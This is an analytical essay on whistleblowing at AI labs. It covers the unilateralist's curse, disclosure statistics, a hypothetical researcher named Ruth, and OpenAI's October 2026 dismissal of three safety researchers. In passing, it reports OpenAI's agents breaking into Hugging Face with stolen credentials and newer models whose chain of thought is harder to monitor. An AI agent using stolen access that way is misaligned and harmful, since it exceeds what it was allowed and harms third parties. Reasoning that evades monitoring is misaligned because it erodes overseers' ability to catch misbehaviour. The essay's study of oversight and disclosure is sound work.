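Ruth is one of 20 people at the lab who have seen the results. Suppose that publishing them in full would do more harm than good, and that each of the 20 has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group errs because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most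 overestimated the prize.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their reasoning, or require stronger evidence before acting because they know the others have held back. They can also adopt the policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought," following the group's decision while continuing to disagree with it.

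Requiring even a little agreement makes a wrongful publication much less likely. If Ruth's colleagues published only when at least two of the 20 had independently decided to, the chance would fall from 64% to 26%. If they required at least three, it would be under 8%.

Demanding stronger evidence can also prevent useful disclosures. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calculates how often this happens when people take into account that their choice matters only if everyone else stays silent. If there are 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, someone who favours publishing should do so only about 15% of the time. When publishing would do harm, this lowers the chance that someone publishes to 43%, from about 99% if everyone who favours publishing does so. But when publishing would do good, there is about an 18% chance that nobody publishes. A majority vote among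 the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

A vote at Ruth's lab would be less reliable than that, because the lab pays all the voters and they may lean the same way. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar objection about Daniel Ellsberg, whose colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that the vote might have included outsiders, and that people may remember successful acts of unilateral bravery better than failed ones. They also allow that the curse may do some good where other pressures already make people too timid. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting, and a manager could use it that way.

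Managers are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If several labs have models of similar strength, the lab that considers the danger smallest will release its model first. Armstrong argues that large technology companies should allow for this before they launch something that regulators could not easily undo. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated fields, and expects future AI to belong to all three.

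Armstrong also argues that institutions often make the curse harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. A confidential report to a regulator works in much the same way, so the curse gives Ruth little reason not to make one, though it does give her a strong reason not to post the results online.

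### Leaving it to somebody else

The opposite failure happens when everyone at the lab thinks the announcement is false but waits for someone else to object. Suppose a lone witness would speak up 90% of the time, but each of 20 witnesses would do so only 2% of the time because they expect someone else to. The chance that anyone speaks up then falls to 33%.

Ruth therefore can't learn much from her colleagues' silence, and she should ask them what they think of the figures. In the model of the curse, people keep quiet because they judge that acting would do harm, but real employees often have other reasons. *The Sound of Silence*, from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, reports a survey of public servants who had not spoken up about harassment and similar behaviour. Of these, 54% thought speaking up would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal.

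Many people who see wrongdoing report it. Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, surveyed 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. Of those who had seen wrongdoing, 74% in the public sector and 69% in the private sector had reported it. Most studies find that about half do. Brown thinks the sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the participating organisations already cared about whistleblowing. Open Forum's *Public servants shy from blowing the whistle* describes a study based on a census of Australian government staff, in which only 33% of those who had directly witnessed corruption reported it internally.

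Such figures do not clearly show whether people with an assigned duty to report do so more often. Brown's reporting rates combine ordinary employees with 5,170 managers and 2,897 governance staff. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008), which drew on 7,663 officials in 118 agencies, does separate "role reporters" from others. But the term covers only people who received an official report of the wrongdoing, and managers who reported their own subordinates. Ruth found the problem herself and is reporting on people above her, so she would not count.

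Conscience may affect the decision to disclose more than the job description does. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns were a better predictor of who reported than fear of reprisal. The finding is a correlation, and people may describe their motives generously after the event.

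The evidence on AI lab staff is thinner. In interviews for AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many insiders did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can also take an anonymous AIWI survey about what stops people from speaking up. The survey has ethics approval from Coventry University and includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the results can't be used to estimate how common any view is because the respondents volunteer.

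### How often disclosure works

Nobody can tell Ruth how often disclosures succeed. In all six of AIWI's named cases, the company changed something afterwards. But AIWI chose its 22 cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70, and people seldom write up disclosures that achieved nothing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* acknowledges a similar bias in its 30 cases, which include only whistleblowers who succeeded.

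Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers bring to light 40% of discovered fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. This shows that whistleblowers matter, but not how often a given report succeeds. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Many useful tips never qualify for an award, and awards often come years later, but most tips evidently achieve little.

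The evidence on internal reports is a little better. Brown cites a study of more than a million reports at 937 American companies, which found that internal reporting systems led to fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. But well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Even so, the finding should encourage Ruth to make a serious attempt inside the lab before she leaves it.

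### When Ruth must disclose

A rough calculation shows why the choice of recipient matters. Let *c* be Ruth's confidence that the announcement is false, *w* the chance that disclosing will work, *H* the harm that a successful disclosure would prevent, and *K* the harm of a false alarm. Disclosure does more good than harm on average if *cwH* is greater than (1 − *c*)*K*. After the first trial, *c* is about two in three. If *w* is only one in ten, disclosure is still worthwhile as long as *K* is less than a fifth of *H*. A mistaken report to the attorney general might delay the lab by two weeks and embarrass it somewhat, which is far less harmful than a poisoning that kills hundreds. But publishing the prompts could itself cause a poisoning, whether or not Ruth was right about the threshold.

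The sum leaves out her promise of confidentiality and what she stands to lose, so it helps show what she may do but can't prove that she must do it. Whether she has a duty also depends on how the lab replies.

| Ruth's confidence | Possible harm | The lab's reply | What Ruth may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | Hundreds of deaths | It postpones the announcement and repeats the trial | She should wait |
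| Two in three | Hundreds of deaths | It refuses to repeat the trial and announces that the model is below the threshold | She may report to a regulator, and should say how unsure she is |
| Nine in ten | Hundreds of deaths | It announces that the model is below the threshold | She must get the finding to a regulator or another outsider able to check it, unless the cost to her would be ruinous |
| Nine in ten | Hundreds of deaths | It publishes both figures and says that its managers prefer the lower one | She has no false assurance to correct, but may still report the danger to a regulator |
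| Nine in ten | Modest financial losses | It announces that the model is below the threshold | She may report the false statement, but can reasonably decide that a recorded dissent is enough |

Ruth's permission to disclose becomes a duty when she has good evidence of a grave danger and the lab uses her work to deny it. De George would also require strong evidence that disclosure will prevent the harm, which she can almost never have. But the lab is telling people that its tests showed the model was below the threshold. Because she ran those tests, she has a reason to correct the statement even if the regulator may ignore her.

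If a professional has 19 colleagues who know the same facts, she still has a duty to disclose them until one of her colleagues has actually done so. All 20 could sign one report, which would be harder to dismiss and would protect each of them better than if each decided separately.

Suppose Ruth reports to the attorney general and hears nothing, and the lab keeps repeating its claim after the release. She may then say publicly that the announcement misstates the tests, as long as she leaves out the prompts and anything else that would help users bypass the safeguards. It is much harder to argue that she must speak publicly, because the law would probably not protect her and the attorney general might have looked into her report and found that she was wrong. Before she decides, she should ask the attorney general's office whether that happened.

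## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

Ruth's job doesn't involve outside evaluators, so she can assume she needs the lab's permission before calling one. Other safety staff work with evaluators regularly and have a harder time knowing what they may share. That uncertainty is part of a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026.

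*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They disputed the accusation and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust".

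### The researchers' jobs

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had also co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the reasoning of its newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", as in the July petition "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

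Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out with stolen credentials. According to Nolan, OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

METR published the results on 26 August under a title that called the investigation "brief". OpenAI cited the results when Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked it to explain the incident, according to a follow-up letter from his office. Casar replied that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, his office said.

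### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said in its statement of 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The answers to NPR and Forlini are only loosely consistent, because if the problem went beyond the work with evaluators, some of it presumably arose in that work.

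OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires "a high degree of trust". In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Journalists have reported more than OpenAI has said publicly. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that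 at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The company therefore had recent reason to worry about secrets getting out.

### The researchers' account

Each of the three describes a different conversation about why they were losing their job:

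| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He worked in coordination with board members and executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
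| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, IT had not removed it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to send the three researchers any specific concerns in writing.

They also answer accusations they say they heard only as rumours. They deny being the source for *The Information*'s 1 September article about the difficulty of monitoring Astra, and say the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Another rumour was about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

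The researchers write that they acted in line with OpenAI's mission and "within the working norms of the time". This is a weaker claim than that they followed every written rule. If OpenAI's staff routinely shared things that its policies forbade, the researchers could have followed those norms and still broken the policies, so both sides could be telling the truth. The dispute would then be about whether it was fair to dismiss three people for something that many others did.

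### What outsiders still don't know

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, or that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI alleges that the researchers broke its rules, which they allege were an excuse to dismiss them. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which rules it means, what information the researchers shared or who received it. Press reports named Greenblatt and described the information as model designs and as infrastructure, though these descriptions may not refer to the same material. It is also unknown whether any of the information revealed a danger to the public.

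The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak can hardly mean this literally, since he was the contact for METR, which was examining unpublished records. He presumably means he shared nothing without permission, so whether his denial is true depends on what OpenAI had permitted.

### Reactions since October

In an early post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for the facts before judging them.

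Bullock is surely right about a law that protected any disclosure to any group calling itself a safety organisation, since staff could send trade secrets almost anywhere. A law that protected only disclosures of overruled findings to evaluators the company has engaged would avoid most of that problem.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Their 11 sets of questions covered what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November but could not compel a reply by letter, and none appears to be public.

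The lawmakers also brought up a *New York Times* report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

When news of the dismissals broke, California's attorney general had already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is about the dismissals, but each gives staff a way to disclose what they know to officials with an obvious interest in it.

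In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. On 12 September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days after that. The timing looks bad, but the accusation is too simple. A company can agree to an audit without allowing every employee to give the auditors any file. Wang also says that the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was an email, which has nothing to do with evaluators. Koch et al. argue more convincingly that under self-policing the public has to take the company's word for what happened.

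The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of the organisations to assess its models from inside. OpenAI has not withdrawn its accusation, which the researchers deny.

### Was it whistleblowing?

Casar and his colleagues called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say that all their outside contacts were part of their jobs. If that is true, they were not blowing the whistle. When a company invites an evaluator to investigate an incident and appoints an employee to answer the evaluator's questions, the employee's answers are the company's own disclosures, just as the books are when an accountant shows them to auditors who asked for them.

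Sharing information can count as whistleblowing only if it is unauthorised and concerns serious wrongdoing or an unacceptable risk. An employee who told METR that the company was hiding the logs of a second break-in would be a whistleblower. An employee who sent the design of an unreleased model to a friend at another organisation, hoping for useful comments, would be leaking, even if the intention was good.

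The hardest case lies between these two, and it may be close to the real one. A new design can be a valuable trade secret and also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee alarmed by this can warn an outsider that the next model will be harder to monitor without explaining the design. In a paper that Koch cites, OpenAI itself has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, so a company can evidently admit this much. If the researchers did pass on something about Astra, it matters a good deal whether they disclosed only the warning or also the design.

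The researchers would have trouble arguing both that OpenAI authorised the sharing and that it was justified as whistleblowing. If OpenAI authorised it, they don't need a whistleblower's justification. If it didn't, they would have to show that there was a serious danger, that they had tried to deal with it internally, and that they revealed no more than necessary. Their letter warns in general terms about models that nobody can monitor, but it doesn't describe a hidden danger that they had to disclose outside the company.

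### Whether the role included choosing what to share

All three had a good claim to a public-interest role, at least for part of their work. They assessed risks or organised the arguments that a system was safe, they saw evidence that outsiders could not, and OpenAI relied publicly on its safety work. On MacDougall's argument, they didn't have to defer to executives about how dangerous a model was. But they still owed OpenAI confidentiality, so their independence in judging risk didn't by itself entitle them to decide who received the evidence.

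Korbak's role as METR's contact gave him a better claim to some discretion. Nobody could have listed in advance every log that METR might ask about in a six-day investigation, and OpenAI was still working out its procedures. A reasonable person in his position would assume that he could share whatever answered the evaluators' questions unless told otherwise, but not that he could share the design of the next model merely because METR might find it interesting.

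Suppose a contact for such an investigation learns about the earlier warnings to executives and thinks METR can't properly explain the incident without them. The company could say the warnings fall outside an investigation of what the agents did. The contact should ask for permission to pass them on. If the company refuses, the contact could tell METR only that relevant material exists and that the company has decided not to provide it. METR could then press for the material or tell its readers that something was missing.

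This would protect most of the company's secrets while preventing the company from presenting the investigation as more complete than it was. The case for doing it even without permission is stronger if the company is citing the investigation to reassure Congress. In the real investigation, METR was open about how brief its work had been, and nobody has publicly accused Korbak of finding a gap and saying too much about it.

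### What each side would have to show

To justify the dismissals, OpenAI would need to produce the rule each researcher broke, evidence that the researcher knew the rule, and the message or document that broke it. It would need to show that Korbak gave METR or someone else something OpenAI had not agreed to provide, that Balesni shared a detail his managers had not cleared, and that Wang opened the email on purpose or used what she read. If Wang opened it by accident and reported it within minutes, dismissal was far too harsh.

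The reported Signal settings prove little. Many people turn on disappearing messages for privacy, and Redwood's staff had examined OpenAI's records with its permission, so some contact with them was legitimate. But people who handle sensitive evidence should avoid channels that delete the record. If the messages no longer exist, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what the researchers revealed or whether any of it was improper.

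The researchers would need their managers' approvals, the versions of documents from which Balesni had removed sensitive details, and Wang's requests to IT. OpenAI probably holds most of these. To show that the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, they would need further evidence, such as colleagues who shared similar material and kept their jobs, or executives who had complained about their safety work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That would give OpenAI's leaders a possible motive, but the three could still have broken rules.

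OpenAI may also have dismissed the three researchers for a real breach that it would have forgiven in less troublesome employees. California's burden-of-proof rules would then help them if they had made protected internal reports about catastrophic risk, but they haven't publicly identified a specific report.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could hire an independent lawyer to read the policies and the surviving messages. Without revealing OpenAI's secrets, the lawyer could then say publicly whether each person broke a written rule and whether OpenAI had enforced that rule against others.

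### Rules for sharing with outside evaluators

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its memo, OpenAI endorsed their recommendations. The company had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, partly for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that sharing documents this way was normal at the time.

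There are good arguments for tight rules on what employees may share with evaluators. Evaluators often work with several labs, so a secret shared with one is more likely to reach a competitor, even if everyone behaves honestly. Information may also be easier to steal from a small non-profit than from the lab. And if each employee decides alone what an evaluator should see, the company's secrets are only as safe as its least cautious employee makes them.

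The main argument for loose rules is that evaluators can't find problems in material they never see. If lawyers take two days to approve each answer, evaluators with six days of access can ask at most three rounds of questions. Lawyers may also hold back whatever looks awkward for the company, which is often what the evaluator most needs. Researchers who know the system can tell an evaluator which log matters, but they will stop volunteering this if a mistake could get them fired.

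Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of information. The contact should be able to share test results and records of the incident under review immediately. Sharing model designs and infrastructure details should require approval from a named person, who has to answer within a day. Nobody should share model weights or passwords with an evaluator informally. A lab could set much stricter rules and still be fair to its staff if it wrote them down first. Strict rules that staff have to guess at are the worst kind, because careful people will share almost nothing while confident people keep sharing as before.

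The rules should also cover requests that the company refuses. The company should record each refusal, the contact should be free to tell the evaluator about it, and the evaluator should be free to publish that the company withheld something. The company and the evaluator should each keep a copy of their routine exchanges, which would settle most arguments like the one about the Signal chats.

However, a shared record would deter anyone who wanted to tell the evaluator that managers had suppressed a finding, so staff need a separate, confidential way to report it.

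Penalties should depend on what the employee knew. Someone who misreads a new rule and reports the mistake needs a correction, while someone who knowingly sends out a secret design can expect to be fired. OpenAI may reply that its policies were already clear. If so, it could probably publish the relevant passages without revealing anything valuable. Its silence so far is only weak evidence that the policies were unclear, since its lawyers may have advised it to say nothing in case the researchers sue.

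Employees have little power to demand such rules, but evaluators have more. A lab can't tell the public that METR has examined its models unless METR agrees to examine them. Before it starts, METR could ask the lab to state in writing what its staff may share and that it won't punish them for sharing it.
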